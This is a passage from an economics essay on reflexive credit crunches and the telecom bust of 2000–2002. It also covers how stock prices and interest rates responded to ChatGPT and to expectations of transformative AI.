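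Credit can work the same way. In a 2009 lecture, Soros described lenders in a property boom who assume that a building's value doesn't depend on how easily people can borrow to buy it. Easy credit raises property prices, higher prices mean fewer defaults, and lenders respond by relaxing their standards. When the trend reverses, borrowers have to sell, and their sales lower the value of the property that secures other loans. This is why he expects a bust to be shorter and steeper than the boom before it.

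According to Soros, what he calls negative feedback can end the process at any stage. For example, investors may notice their mistake or a government may step in. But he admits that his theory cannot predict when this will happen. He thought the emerging-market crisis of 1997 and 1998 would end a long expansion of credit, but the expansion continued for another decade. His theory also has no equations for calculating how large the effect should be.

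### When collateral loses value

*Credit Cycles* (Kiyotaki and Moore, 1997) models the link between credit and collateral, the property a lender can take if a borrower doesn't repay. In the model, farmers borrow from gatherers, and both grow fruit on land. A farmer can abandon the crop at any time, leaving the lender with only the land, so lenders never lend more than the land will sell for when the loan is due. Farmers borrow up to this limit to buy land and pay the rest of the price themselves.

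After one bad harvest, farmers have less money of their own, so they buy less land. Their next harvest is then smaller, and they buy less land again the year after. The gatherers take over the land but get less fruit from it, so they will buy only at a lower price. The price of land today depends on its expected use in every later year, so it falls immediately to reflect all those years of weak demand. The lower price reduces the farmers' wealth a second time and lowers the amount they can borrow.

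Kiyotaki and Moore calculated that expected weak demand in later years lowers the land price more than weak demand in the first year does, by a factor of one divided by the interest rate. At an interest rate of 2% per period, that makes the effect fifty times as large. They add in a footnote that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects farmers to hold little land in the future, land is cheap today, so farmers cannot borrow much against it and end up with little land.

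The fall ends because the gatherers have no debts and keep buying as land gets cheaper. The farmers then gradually rebuild their wealth from later harvests.

Economists disagree about how strong the effect is in practice. *Credit Cycles Redux* (Cordoba and Ripoll, 2004) found that it is usually small under more standard assumptions about how people save and how firms produce. *Collateral Constraints and Land Price Dynamics* (Kunieda and Kuwahara, 2026) tested the model on land prices in Tokyo, Osaka and Hyogo. Each year's price depended on the prices of the two years before, as the model predicts when borrowers are at their borrowing limit, and the pattern changed when Japan's property bubble burst in the early 1990s. However, prices can follow the same pattern for other reasons.

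Investment funds that borrow face a similar limit. Suppose a fund owns loans worth 100, owes 50, and must keep its debt to no more than half of its assets. If the loans fall 10% in price, the fund has assets of 90 and can owe at most 45. It has to sell 10 of loans to repay debt, which leaves it with 80 of loans and 40 of debt. Selling only 5 would leave it over the limit, because the sale also reduces its assets.

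Now suppose that many funds own the same kind of loan under the same limit, and that their sales push the price down another 5%. The fund's loans are now worth 76 against a debt of 40, so it is over the limit again and has to sell 4 more. If prices keep responding in proportion to what the funds sell, the third round is smaller still:

| Fall in price | Loans after the fall | Debt before selling | Must sell | Loans left | Debt left |
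|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 50 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| 5% | 76 | 40 | 4 | 72 | 36 |
| 2% | 70.6 | 36 | 1.4 | 69.1 | 34.6 |

By the time the selling stops, the fund has sold about 16 and the price has fallen about 17% instead of 10%. How much the fund sells and how far the price falls depend on the buyers. If the first round of sales had lowered the price by 12.5% instead of 5%, the fund would have had to sell another 10 in the second round, as much as in the first.

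Buyers who don't rely on debt can stop the spiral, as the gatherers do in the model. The fund's lenders can also stop it by relaxing the limit, or its owners by putting in more money. A cautious fund may never start selling. With debts of 40 instead of 50, it could absorb a 20% fall in price before it reached the limit.

### The financial accelerator

Many companies have little land or machinery to pledge, but lenders still care how much of the owners' own money is at stake. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist put this idea into a model of the whole economy in *The Financial Accelerator in a Quantitative Business Cycle Framework* (1999). They assumed that when a borrower fails to pay, the lender must spend money to find out what is left. Lenders charge for this risk in advance, and charge more when borrowers have less of their own money in the business.

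A company with 100 of assets and 50 of debt has 50 of its own money at stake. If the assets fall 10% in value, its stake falls 20%, to 40, and debt now equals 56% of their value. New loans cost more, so the company invests less. When many companies do the same, demand for buildings and equipment drops and their prices fall again, which reduces every company's stake further.

The loop resembles the farmers' problem, but here credit becomes more expensive instead of hitting a fixed ceiling. To estimate its size, Bernanke and his co-authors assumed that typical borrowers funded half of their assets with their own money and borrowed the rest at about two percentage points above the safe interest rate. In their model, the accelerator increased the effect of an unexpected interest rate change on output by about 50% and nearly doubled its effect on investment. Companies recover by rebuilding their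 stake out of profits or by selling new shares, and a central bank can help by cutting interest rates.

These estimates apply to an ordinary recession. The calculation assumes small disturbances around a normal state of the economy, so it can't describe a panic in which lenders withdraw altogether.

### Lenders who wait for one another

In 2008 and 2009 banks became reluctant to lend even to businesses outside finance. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Market Freezes* (Bebchuk and Goldstein, 2011) showed how this could happen without irrational fear or a shortage of good borrowers. Companies buy from one another and sell to one another's employees, so a loan to one company is safer when the others can borrow too. A bank may therefore refuse a good borrower because it expects other banks to refuse theirs.

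In the model, each bank chooses between buying safe government bonds and lending to a company with a good project. The loan pays off only if the economy is strong enough or enough other companies get loans; otherwise, the bank loses everything it lent. When the economy is very strong, every bank lends, and when it is very weak, none does. In between, each bank's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

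In a simple example, the economy's strength ranges from 0 to 1, and loans succeed if that strength plus the share of banks that lend is at least 1. Loans pay 10% and government bonds pay 4%. Each bank has slightly different information about the economy. An undecided bank cannot tell whether the others are more or less hopeful, so it treats every share of banks lending, from none to all, as equally likely. If the economy's strength is 0.6, at least 40% of banks must lend for loans to succeed, and the undecided bank sees a 60% chance of that. But it needs a chance of about 94.5% to match the return on bonds, because 0.945 × 1.10 is about 1.04. Banks therefore lend only if the economy's strength is at least about 0.945, even though every loan would succeed at a strength of 0.1 if all banks lent.

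This example is extreme because it assumes the bank loses everything when a loan fails. A bank that expected to get back 90 cents on the dollar would need only a 70% chance of success.

Bad economic news can make banks stop lending. So can losses on their other investments, because each bank then expects the others to have less to lend. Cutting interest rates makes bonds less attractive but may not be enough to restart lending. In the example, a cut from 4% to zero lowers the required strength only from 0.945 to 0.909. Bebchuk and Goldstein found that giving banks new capital also helps but cannot rule out a freeze, because banks may keep the money instead of lending it. A government can lend directly to companies, though it is worse than a bank at telling good projects from bad ones. Bebchuk and Goldstein also note that a single large lender would avoid the problem because it would not have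 to guess what others will do.

The theory applies only where companies mostly benefit from one another's success. A software company whose rival can't get a loan may pick up the rival's customers. Lenders can also withdraw because they suspect that borrowers or sellers know more than they do. Benmelech and Bergman's *Credit Market Freezes* studied the crises of 1873 and 2008–09 and found that bonds became harder to trade as they lost value, which fits this explanation. A buyer needs to know little about a company when its bond looks certain to pay in full, but once repayment is in doubt, the buyer has to worry that the seller knows something bad about the company.

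### Loans that fall due at a bad time

Most companies refinance their long-term debts rather than paying them off out of earnings. When a loan falls due, they take out a new one to repay it. *Rollover Risk and Credit Risk* (He and Xiong, 2011; journal version 2012) showed how a poor market for new debt can cause a company to fail.

In their model, a company continually replaces maturing bonds with new ones. Bondholders sometimes have to sell in a hurry, and selling has a cost. When that cost rises, buyers pay less for new bonds, but the company still owes the full amount on the old ones, so its owners have to make up the difference. They do this only while the company is worth keeping, and the more they have to pay, the sooner they let it default. Bond buyers expect this, so they pay even less for the new bonds.

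He and Xiong illustrate the cost with a company that has a billion shares worth $10 each and $10 billion of debt due now. If its new bonds raise only $9 billion, it has to sell new shares to cover the remaining $1 billion, and the share price drops to $9. If the trouble lasts until more debt falls due, the price drops further.

They also estimated the effect on credit spreads. If the cost of trading adds one percentage point to the spread of a risky company whose debt lasts a year, the greater danger of default adds another 0.7 points. For a somewhat safer company with six-year debt, it adds about 0.3 points. Longer loans help because fewer of them fall due while the market is bad. Spare cash and bank credit lines also reduce the need to refinance in a bad market, as long as they last.

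The example firm from earlier shows how this could happen with AI. It is worth $2,000 million. Suppose it also has an $800 million loan due in five years and pays the interest as it goes. If all goes well, the firm's value grows 4% a year to about $2,433 million. The loan is then 33% of the firm's value, so a lender would have little reason to refuse a new loan.

But suppose that when the loan falls due, investors see a 5% chance of ruin in each following year. The firm has lost no revenue and still expects to earn 122 million dollars next year if it survives. But its value has fallen to about 1,133 million, and the same loan is now 71% of that value. A lender that caps loans at half of a firm's value would offer 567 million, leaving the firm short by 233 million, or nearly two years of earnings.

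A lender that looks at earnings instead would see less of a problem. With a 5% yearly chance of ruin, the break-even interest rate calculated earlier was 9.5%. At that rate, interest on the full 800 million dollars is 76 million a year, compared with 32 million without that risk. Next year's earnings cover either amount. Whether the firm gets its loan therefore depends partly on which measure the lender uses.

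The owners also have a good reason to cover the shortfall, because their stake is still worth 333 million dollars after subtracting the debt. The firm fails only if they can't raise the money or have become more pessimistic themselves. If they believed the firm had a 10% chance of ruin each year, they would value it at about 711 million dollars, less than it owes, and would hand it over to the lender. If they and the lender were wrong about AI, a healthy firm would have failed only because of their fear.

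### Three conditions for a reflexive credit crunch

Lending also falls when borrowers really are worse risks, so a crunch counts as reflexive only if it meets three conditions.

If fear causes the credit cutoff, share prices, credit spreads or surveys of lenders have to worsen before the borrowers' revenue and repayments do. This timing is necessary but weak evidence, because prices also fall in advance when investors correctly foresee trouble.

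To show that fear reduced lending, we need evidence that lenders refused loans to companies whose current results had not changed, or charged them much more. A drop in total lending is not enough evidence, since companies also borrow less when they see fewer investments worth making.

**Some borrowers fail that would otherwise have survived.** This is the hardest condition to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened with normal access to credit. One way is to compare similar companies whose loans fall due at different times, as two studies cited by He and Xiong did for the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Companies outside finance with more long-term debt about to fall due cut investment more than the others, and their credit spreads rose more. The due dates had been fixed years earlier, so differences in the quality of the businesses probably don't explain the results. But the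 studies measured investment and borrowing costs, and a company can cut investment and still survive.

### The telecom bust of 2000 to 2002

Phone and internet companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to build new networks. Telecom and cable companies still had about $306 billion of debt at the end of 2002, and 74 telecom companies had defaulted on $112.6 billion since 1999. These figures come from the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P), and Converge Digest (2003) took them from *The Wall Street Journal*. Another $63 billion was due by the end of 2005, and the most indebted companies were unlikely to be able to refinance it.

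Share prices began falling before most of the defaults. The Nasdaq index of telecom shares fell 92% from its peak in March 2000, according to the newsletter Left Business Observer. Treasury & Risk's *Bond Defaults Go Global* (2001) reports that S&P counted $34.3 billion of bond defaults worldwide, across all industries, in 2000. The total rose to $115.4 billion in 2001 and $177.1 billion in 2002, according to The Irish Times' *Record $177bn of bonds defaulted*. Telecom companies accounted for more than half of the 2002 amount, according to figures from the rating agency Moody's in Investment Executive. The first condition therefore holds, though investors who correctly foresaw the defaults would also have sold early.

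Credit also became scarce well beyond telecom. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) recorded that companies with low credit ratings almost stopped selling bonds on international markets in May 2002. In late June the phone company WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts, and investors feared that other companies had done the same. In July even highly rated US companies nearly stopped selling bonds on these markets. Net borrowing there by private companies and banks fell 58% from the previous quarter to $121 billion in the third quarter, BIS data show.

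Some of that drop was the borrowers' own choice. BIS noted in its annual report the following year that companies were borrowing less to repair their finances after the boom. Telecom companies were also building less. The consultancy Caslon Analytics put their investment in rich countries at about $230 billion in 2000 and $194 billion in 2001, and estimated that US companies may have cut spending by another 47% in 2002. Those figures do not separate companies that couldn't borrow from companies that already had too much cable.

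Some telecom failures appear to have caused others. Telecom companies were among one another's biggest customers, so a few bankruptcies took revenue away from the rest and led to more, according to a J.P. Morgan analyst in an article reposted by Global Policy Forum. Bebchuk and Goldstein later assumed this kind of dependence. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, listed the disappearance of outside capital among the industry's troubles, alongside fierce competition and a slowing economy. Gopalan, Song and Yerramilli (2014) name WorldCom among the companies whose trouble replacing short-term debt worsened their operating losses and led to sudden collapse.

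But most of the evidence points to overbuilding. By mid-2001 companies around the world had 20.1 million miles of optical fiber for sale, and about a year later customers were using 5% of it, according to Left Business Observer. A Citigroup banker said in Institutional Investor's *A Necessary Evil* that the bankruptcies were needed because the industry had too much capacity. Across all industries, 76% of the bonds that defaulted in 2001 had been issued between 1997 and 1999, so much of the bad lending dated from years when credit was easy. Investors in defaulted communications bonds recovered about 17 cents on the dollar in 2002. Forced sales may have pushed that figure down, but healthy businesses that had merely failed to refinance should have been worth far more.

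The default records also look less like a chain reaction on closer inspection. The amount in default rose 53% in 2002, but the number of companies defaulting fell from 211 to 194. Defaults on high-yield bonds, which risky companies issue, reached a record 4.95% of the market in the third quarter. According to *Defaults & Returns on High Yield Bonds*, WorldCom alone accounted for about three-quarters of that, and the rate would have been 1.2% without it. WorldCom had hidden billions of dollars of expenses, so its lenders' fear was justified.

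Investors probably became too fearful for a few months. The same study found that high-yield bonds paid 10.1 percentage points more than government bonds, a gap over 5 points above the historical average, and suggested that investors had sold too much. Corporate bonds then rallied strongly from late 2002 into the first half of 2003. Highly rated companies that couldn't sell bonds in July had to wait, but there was no wave of failures among them. This part of the episode meets the first two conditions but not the third.

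Fear and scarce credit may have put some telecom companies out of business that would otherwise have survived until demand caught up, but the totals don't show how many. To find out, researchers would have to compare companies that had to refinance in 2002 with companies that had similar networks and debts but could wait until 2005. Without that comparison, the best reading is that overbuilding and fraud caused most of the losses and scarce credit made them worse.

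## November 2022 to 2024: the first measured reactions to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and computer code on request, on November 30, 2022. It had a million users within five days. Anyone could try ChatGPT at once, whereas Edison had announced his electric light without a working lamp. Economists also had daily prices for thousands of shares, which they don't have for the gas panic.

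*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, May 2023) was an early measurement of the market's reaction to ChatGPT. Investors had favored companies whose employees did work that ChatGPT could do. A longer version, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), added evidence on hiring, pay and profits.

### Scoring companies by their employees' tasks

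To compare companies, the researchers measured each one's AI exposure, meaning how far AI could do or change its work. They started with a US government database that divides 923 occupations into 19,265 tasks. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, score each task from its description. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. It scored 0.5 if that would require extra software built on such a model, and 0 otherwise.

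About 14% of tasks scored 1 and another 22% scored 0.5. Writing supporting code for a website scored 1, a paralegal's search through public records scored 0.5, and connecting a heater to its fuel supply scored 0. The scoring took two days and cost $78, according to a later presentation by Eisfeldt, Taska and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI and Firm Values*.

An occupation's score is the average of its task scores. Telemarketers scored 0.96, computer programmers 0.85 and stonemasons 0. A company's score is the average for its occupations, weighted by how many of its employees work in each. The researchers took those numbers from LinkedIn profiles and other résumés as of March 2022. Suppose 30% of a company's staff are programmers, 20% are bookkeeping clerks, who scored 0.87, and 50% are telephone line installers, who scored 0. Its exposure is:

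0.30 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.87 + 0.50 × 0 ≈ 0.43

The average exposure score across 2,518 listed companies was 0.35. Among the largest companies, IBM scored highest at 0.49 and Starbucks lowest at 0.12. Industry explained only 31% of the differences in scores, so the researchers could also compare more and less exposed companies within the same industry.

### The two weeks after the release

An event study needs a window long enough for investors to absorb the news but short enough to exclude other news. Eisfeldt and colleagues chose the release date and the next ten trading days, through December 14, because Twitter users were discussing ChatGPT heavily throughout.

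They sorted shares into five groups by exposure, giving larger companies more weight within each group. For each group, they used the previous six months to estimate how its returns usually moved with the market. They then calculated the group's abnormal return for each day of the window and added these daily figures to get a cumulative abnormal return.

The main test used a hypothetical portfolio called Artificial Minus Human, which buys the most exposed fifth of shares and bets against the least exposed fifth by selling borrowed shares. If the first group's abnormal return is 0.3% on a given day and the second group's is −0.1%, the portfolio's abnormal return is 0.4%.

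Over the window, the portfolio earned an average of 0.44% a day, or about 5% in total. That average was 4.7 times its standard error, a measure of how much it might vary by chance, and researchers usually take anything above about 2 seriously. The two groups' returns did not differ significantly just before or just after the window. If forced selling had caused the gain, one might expect it to reverse in the following three months, but it did not. By March 31, 2023, the portfolio had returned 9.4%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market*.

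A second test used each company's exposure score directly:

CARᵢ = β × exposureᵢ + γ × other characteristicsᵢ + errorᵢ

CARᵢ is company i's cumulative abnormal return, and β measures how much that return rose with exposure. The other characteristics include size and profitability. Without them, the estimate of β was 21.6, so a company with 10 points more exposure gained about 2.2 percentage points more on average. The most and least exposed groups differed by about 18 points of exposure, which implies a return gap of about 4 percentage points, close to the portfolio's result.

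Companies can also gain from AI by selling it, as the chipmaker Nvidia does. The researchers therefore repeated the test without technology and professional service companies, and the portfolio still earned 0.38% a day. They also controlled for four measures of how much a company's products depended on AI. A company one standard deviation (about 8 points) above average in workforce exposure still gained 1.4 percentage points more.

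### Why replaceable workers made a company more valuable

AI could raise profits by replacing employees or by making them more productive. To tell these apart, Eisfeldt and colleagues used the database's distinction between core tasks, which are central to an occupation, and supplemental tasks, which are less important or less common. Employers may need fewer people in an occupation if AI can do its core tasks, but when AI takes over only the supplemental tasks, workers have more time for their main job and may become more valuable.

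The early evidence suggested that AI was replacing workers. In the months after ChatGPT's release, job postings fell about 8% more, and hourly pay 0.6% more, in occupations whose exposure to AI was one standard deviation (about 21 points) higher. The decline in postings was two-thirds larger when all of an occupation's exposure came from core tasks. The same pattern appeared within individual companies, so weak performance at companies with many exposed workers can't fully explain it. IBM announced in May 2023 that it would pause hiring for 7,800 jobs that AI could replace.

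The positive effect on share prices was 75% larger when a company's exposure came entirely from core tasks. Gross profits also rose more at exposed companies, and this held when Eisfeldt and colleagues extended the data to the third quarter of 2024. Analysts raised their earnings forecasts for these companies too, but Dessaint observed in his *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"* (2025) that they had not raised their sales forecasts. We would expect this if the gain came from lower costs.

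The evidence on hiring and profits is weaker than the evidence on share prices. The hiring data begin in 2019, so they include the boom in office hiring after the first pandemic lockdowns. In 2023, employers were cutting back after that boom, and interest rates were also rising. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells. That cost usually excludes back-office pay, so gross profit does not reflect much of the saving that IBM hoped to make.

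Dessaint raised two further objections. First, scoring a task by how much time ChatGPT saves may pick out work where AI replaces people, which would build the conclusion into the measure. Second, the results imply that exposure through supplemental tasks lowers a company's value, even though more productive workers should raise it. In the researchers' estimates, the gain from exposure disappears once about 20% of that exposure comes from supplemental tasks. The researchers' explanation of the share price gains is therefore incomplete, even if the gains are real.

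### Cheaper work and cheaper rivals

Lower labor costs help a company only if it can keep the savings. The example firm from earlier earns $100 million and is worth $2,000 million. Suppose it has revenue of $1,000 million and costs of $900 million, including $300 million for work that AI can help with. If AI cuts that $300 million by 10% and the firm keeps the savings, earnings rise to $130 million. With the same growth and discount rate, the firm is then worth $2,600 million.

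The firm's rivals can use AI too. If competition forces all of the firms to pass on the savings, prices fall 3% and the firm earns $100 million again. If a newcomer offers an AI substitute so cheap that the firm must cut its prices by 8%, revenue falls to $920 million and earnings to $50 million. The firm is then worth $1,000 million, half its original value, even though its costs have fallen.

Eisfeldt and colleagues assumed that companies would keep some of the savings, because many face little competition and have bargaining power over their workers. They also found larger share price gains at companies with valuable data of their own, which newcomers would struggle to copy. But in real estate, rental and leasing, more exposed companies did worse than less exposed ones. In the 2023 version of the paper, they suggested that investors expected newcomers to displace the more exposed companies.

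### Chegg

Chegg sells students subscriptions to homework answers and explanations, which ChatGPT provides for free. On May 1, 2023, Chegg's chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said that students' interest in ChatGPT was slowing the company's growth in new customers. The next day Chegg's shares fell 48%, from $17.60 to about $9.

Revenue was $182.9 million in that quarter and had fallen 72% three years later, to $51.85 million, according to StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) reports that revenue dropped to about $46.5 million in the third quarter of 2026 and that Chegg forecast $38 million to $40 million for the fourth. The shares closed at $1.01 on June 30, 2026, according to FinancialContent's *Chegg, Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:CHGG) Stock Quote* (2026).

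Investors were right to sell Chegg, but they were late and did not mark the shares down enough. Students could see what ChatGPT did with homework in December 2022, yet the shares did not fall steeply until May 2023, after Chegg itself reported the damage. Chegg pays no dividend, so to earn 9% a year until June 2026, someone buying after that fall would have had to pay only about 77 cents a share.

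Chegg had problems besides ChatGPT. Its shares had already lost more than 80% from their peak in early 2021, when many students were learning from home. Chegg later sued Google, saying that Google's AI-written search summaries kept visitors away. Other companies in the same sell-off did much better. Shares in the textbook publisher Pearson, for example, fell about 15% the day Chegg's did but regained the loss within months.

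### Other news in the same window

The 5% result depends on one event, and other major news came out in the same fortnight. On the afternoon of ChatGPT's release, Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, said that interest rate rises might soon slow, and the S&P 500 rose 3%. New inflation figures and another rate rise followed before the window closed. This news could have affected the result because technology companies employ many exposed workers and their shares are especially sensitive to interest rates.

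Adjusting for the market removes some of this effect. Eisfeldt and colleagues also adjusted for the usual returns of small, cheap, profitable and slow-growing companies, which lowered the daily gain from 0.44% to 0.35%. These adjustments can't remove the effect of news about a single large company. Tesla, with a score of 0.28, was probably in the least exposed fifth. Its shares fell about 13% over the window as investors worried about demand for its cars and about Elon Musk being distracted by Twitter. That fall had little to do with ChatGPT, but it widened the measured gap because large companies were weighted more heavily.

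Adding companies to the sample provides less evidence when their returns move together. If 500 exposed companies all rise because investors expect interest rates to fall, they are closer to one observation than to 500. Combining them into a portfolio avoids counting the same movement 500 times, but it leaves only 11 daily returns.

The portfolio's later gains are even harder to interpret. Eisfeldt and Schubert (2024), in *AI and Finance*, link a second rise to GPT-4, a more capable model that OpenAI released on March 14, 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had failed four days earlier, which pushed interest rates down and sent investors toward large technology companies. Investors also knew that GPT-4 was coming, so they didn't learn about it on a single day. Eisfeldt and colleagues decided against an event study of GPT-4 for this reason.

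Whelan (2025), in a discussion of *Generative AI and Firm Values*, recommended testing the portfolio on more events. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, announced on March 31, 2023, offers a test of the opposite case, in which companies lost access to the product. *Boardwalk Empire* (2024) summarizes a study by Bertomeu and colleagues, which found that Italian shares lost 1.3% to 1.8% relative to similar European companies over the following days. A fall makes sense, but this one was large for the loss of one product that few businesses yet relied on. Investors may have feared stricter regulation in general, or the fall may have had other causes.

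Using a language model to score the tasks adds another uncertainty. Eisfeldt and colleagues point out that the model only applied a detailed set of rules and gave very similar scores when they repeated the exercise, but it could have made the same mistakes each time. Random errors would tend to hide a real effect, while a consistent bias toward, say, well-paid office work could create a false one. Companies with higher scores were more likely to discuss generative AI with investors in early 2023, which is somewhat reassuring.

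The portfolio also measures only the difference between groups of companies. If ChatGPT had raised or lowered every share price by the same amount, the result would not have changed. Economists studying what investors expected for the whole economy needed other evidence, such as interest rates.

### Estimating exposure from AI use

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, inferred a company's exposure from how its shares moved when people used more AI, rather than by scoring tasks. Their data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. From January 2024 to April 2026 it handled 380 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. They estimated that OpenRouter accounts for about 2% of worldwide use.

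They combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into a single index of AI use. For each share, they then used the latest 13 weeks to estimate:

Returnᵢ = α + β₁ × growth in AI use + β₂ × market return + error

The number β₁ is the company's AI beta. A high AI beta means the share tended to do well, given the market's return, in weeks when AI use grew quickly. Each week for 108 weeks, from March 2024 to March 2026, Borri and colleagues ranked about 3,400 US shares by AI beta, bought the top fifth, bet against the bottom fifth and measured the return over the next week.

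The strategy earned 0.60% a week, or about 31% a year before compounding and trading costs. Adjusting for the usual returns of different kinds of shares, including those that had recently risen, lowered this to 0.53% a week. Companies with high AI betas also gained 1.7% more than those with low ones in the five trading days after leading developers released new models. The same adjustment halved that gap. In weeks without such releases, the strategy still earned 0.34% a week.

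Eisfeldt and colleagues measured how prices changed when news arrived, while this study measured returns after investors could already have known a company's exposure to AI. Borri and colleagues suggest two explanations for such returns. Investors may demand higher returns for owning shares that depend on AI, or AI may have kept progressing faster than investors expected.

Surprise seems a more likely explanation than a reward for risk. By the displacement argument of Gârleanu and his co-authors, investors should accept *lower* returns on shares that gain from AI. Even if investors did want a reward for the risk, 31% a year would be extraordinarily large. If surprise is the explanation, the returns should shrink once investors' forecasts catch up, but two years of data cannot show whether they will.

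The estimates are also fragile. Thirteen weekly returns are very few for estimating three numbers per company. When every company was weighted equally, the strategy earned 0.29% a week, and the 0.19% that remained after adjustment was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In China the return was slightly negative. AMD makes AI chips, yet it had one of the most negative AI betas in the S&P 500, which casts doubt on whether the measure captures who benefits from AI. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately software developers, and its use can grow simply because it wins customers from other services.

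The AI betas are also barely related to the task scores. When Borri and colleagues converted their betas into scores for occupations, existing measures of exposure, including the one by Eisfeldt and colleagues, explained less than 2% of the differences between occupations. Analytical jobs, which are among the most exposed by task, tended to have lower AI betas. Both studies found that "exposed" companies did well, but the companies were largely different, so the later study does little to confirm the earlier one.

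AI betas may still be related to how companies invest. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) found that companies with higher AI betas increased their capital spending more in the three quarters ending between October 2025 and June 2026. It found no clear difference in research spending after accounting for industry and other characteristics. Companies with higher AI betas may have had better uses for AI, or their rising share prices may have made it easier to pay for investment.

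### From savings to threat

By 2026 many investors saw exposure to AI as a danger. FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk* reports that the research firm Prometeia found investors' earlier optimism about productivity giving way to caution and sometimes pessimism, especially about service companies. The 2026 event study of AI-agent announcements tests this change more directly.

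Intuit, ServiceNow and Adobe were among the 15 most exposed large companies in the 2022 ranking, and their shares fell steeply in the software sell-off of early 2026. Their high scores meant that AI could do much of their employees' work. Investors first expected this to lower the companies' costs, then began to worry that customers or new rivals could use AI to do that work themselves.

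## 2023 to 2025: what interest rates and the DeepSeek shock said about AI

Interest rates may show whether investors expect AI to transform the whole economy, because people's willingness to save depends on how rich they expect to be later.

In January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that long-term interest rates would be far higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. They defined transformative AI as technology that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For their calculations, they assumed it would either raise economic growth to 30% a year or cause human extinction. They developed the argument in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

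### Why both riches and extinction would raise rates

Someone who lends a dollar for a year at a real interest rate r, the rate after inflation, consumes one dollar less now and 1 + r dollars more next year. People are impatient, so they discount next year's enjoyment at some rate ρ. If their consumption grows at a rate g, they will also be richer next year, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. How much less depends on γ, which economists call risk aversion. Doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. There is also a chance δ that a catastrophe kills everyone before the loan is repaid.

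The person is just willing to lend when the dollar given up today is worth the same as the repayment:

1 = (1 + r) × (1 − δ) ÷ [(1 + ρ) × (1 + g)ᵞ]

When all the rates are small, this is close to:

r = ρ + γg + δ

Suppose impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows 2% a year. The real interest rate is then 3%. If everyone expects growth of 30%, the rate is 31%, because people who expect to be much richer soon want to save less and borrow more. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate is about 8%.

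Share prices are harder to interpret. Shares would be worthless after extinction, and even fast growth could lower their value. If γ is 2 and expected growth, g, rises from 2% to 3%, then r rises from 5% to 7% under the equation. The gap between r and g widens from 3 percentage points to 4, so a share loses a quarter of its value under the constant-growth formula, even though profits are expected to grow faster.

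### What the rates implied about AI timelines

At the end of 2022 the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues calculated how much various AI timelines, or forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, should add to that rate:

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
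| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The 45% row uses forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving starts at 2% and rises to 4%. Those odds leave about a 37% chance that it has not arrived after 30 years. If lenders thought its arrival would make money worthless, they would pay only 37% as much for a dollar due in 30 years, which is equivalent to adding about 3.4 points to the yearly rate. This is why the model's 30-year rate is similar whether AI brings riches or extinction: 5.8% if transformative AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone.

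Chow and colleagues concluded that investors saw very little chance of transformative AI within ten years, because real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. Investors did not seem to put high odds on it over 30 to 50 years either. Anyone who disagreed could bet on rising rates, or borrow cheaply and spend the money now.

Real interest rates are much better for ruling out extreme expectations about AI than for measuring modest ones. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add half a percentage point to real rates, but the 30-year real rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and the Federal Reserve. In their historical data, higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to precede faster growth, but the data cover only a few overlapping decades in similar countries, none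 of which grew at close to 30% a year.

### Gains that lenders may not share

The g in the equation is the growth of the lender's own consumption, so a worker who expects AI to reduce their pay has a reason to save more. With impatience of 1% and γ of 1, someone who expects their consumption to shrink by 2% a year would lend at a real rate of −1%.

Chow and colleagues replied that rich people's plans affect interest rates most because rich people own most of the wealth, and that an economy could not grow 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. But the people who gain from AI may mostly own shares, leaving others to set the price of safe bonds. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model on this idea in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract.

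Maresca had earlier reached nearly the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people's share of the AI economy depends on how much they own when the technology arrives. They compete to build up wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%. Unequal gains from AI could therefore raise or lower rates, depending on how people expect to secure a share of those gains.

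### Uncertainty and the difficulty of betting on it

Uncertainty lowers interest rates because an extra dollar is worth most in the futures where people are poor, so they save for those. If s is the standard deviation of growth, a measure of how far it typically strays from its average, the equation without extinction becomes:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²s²

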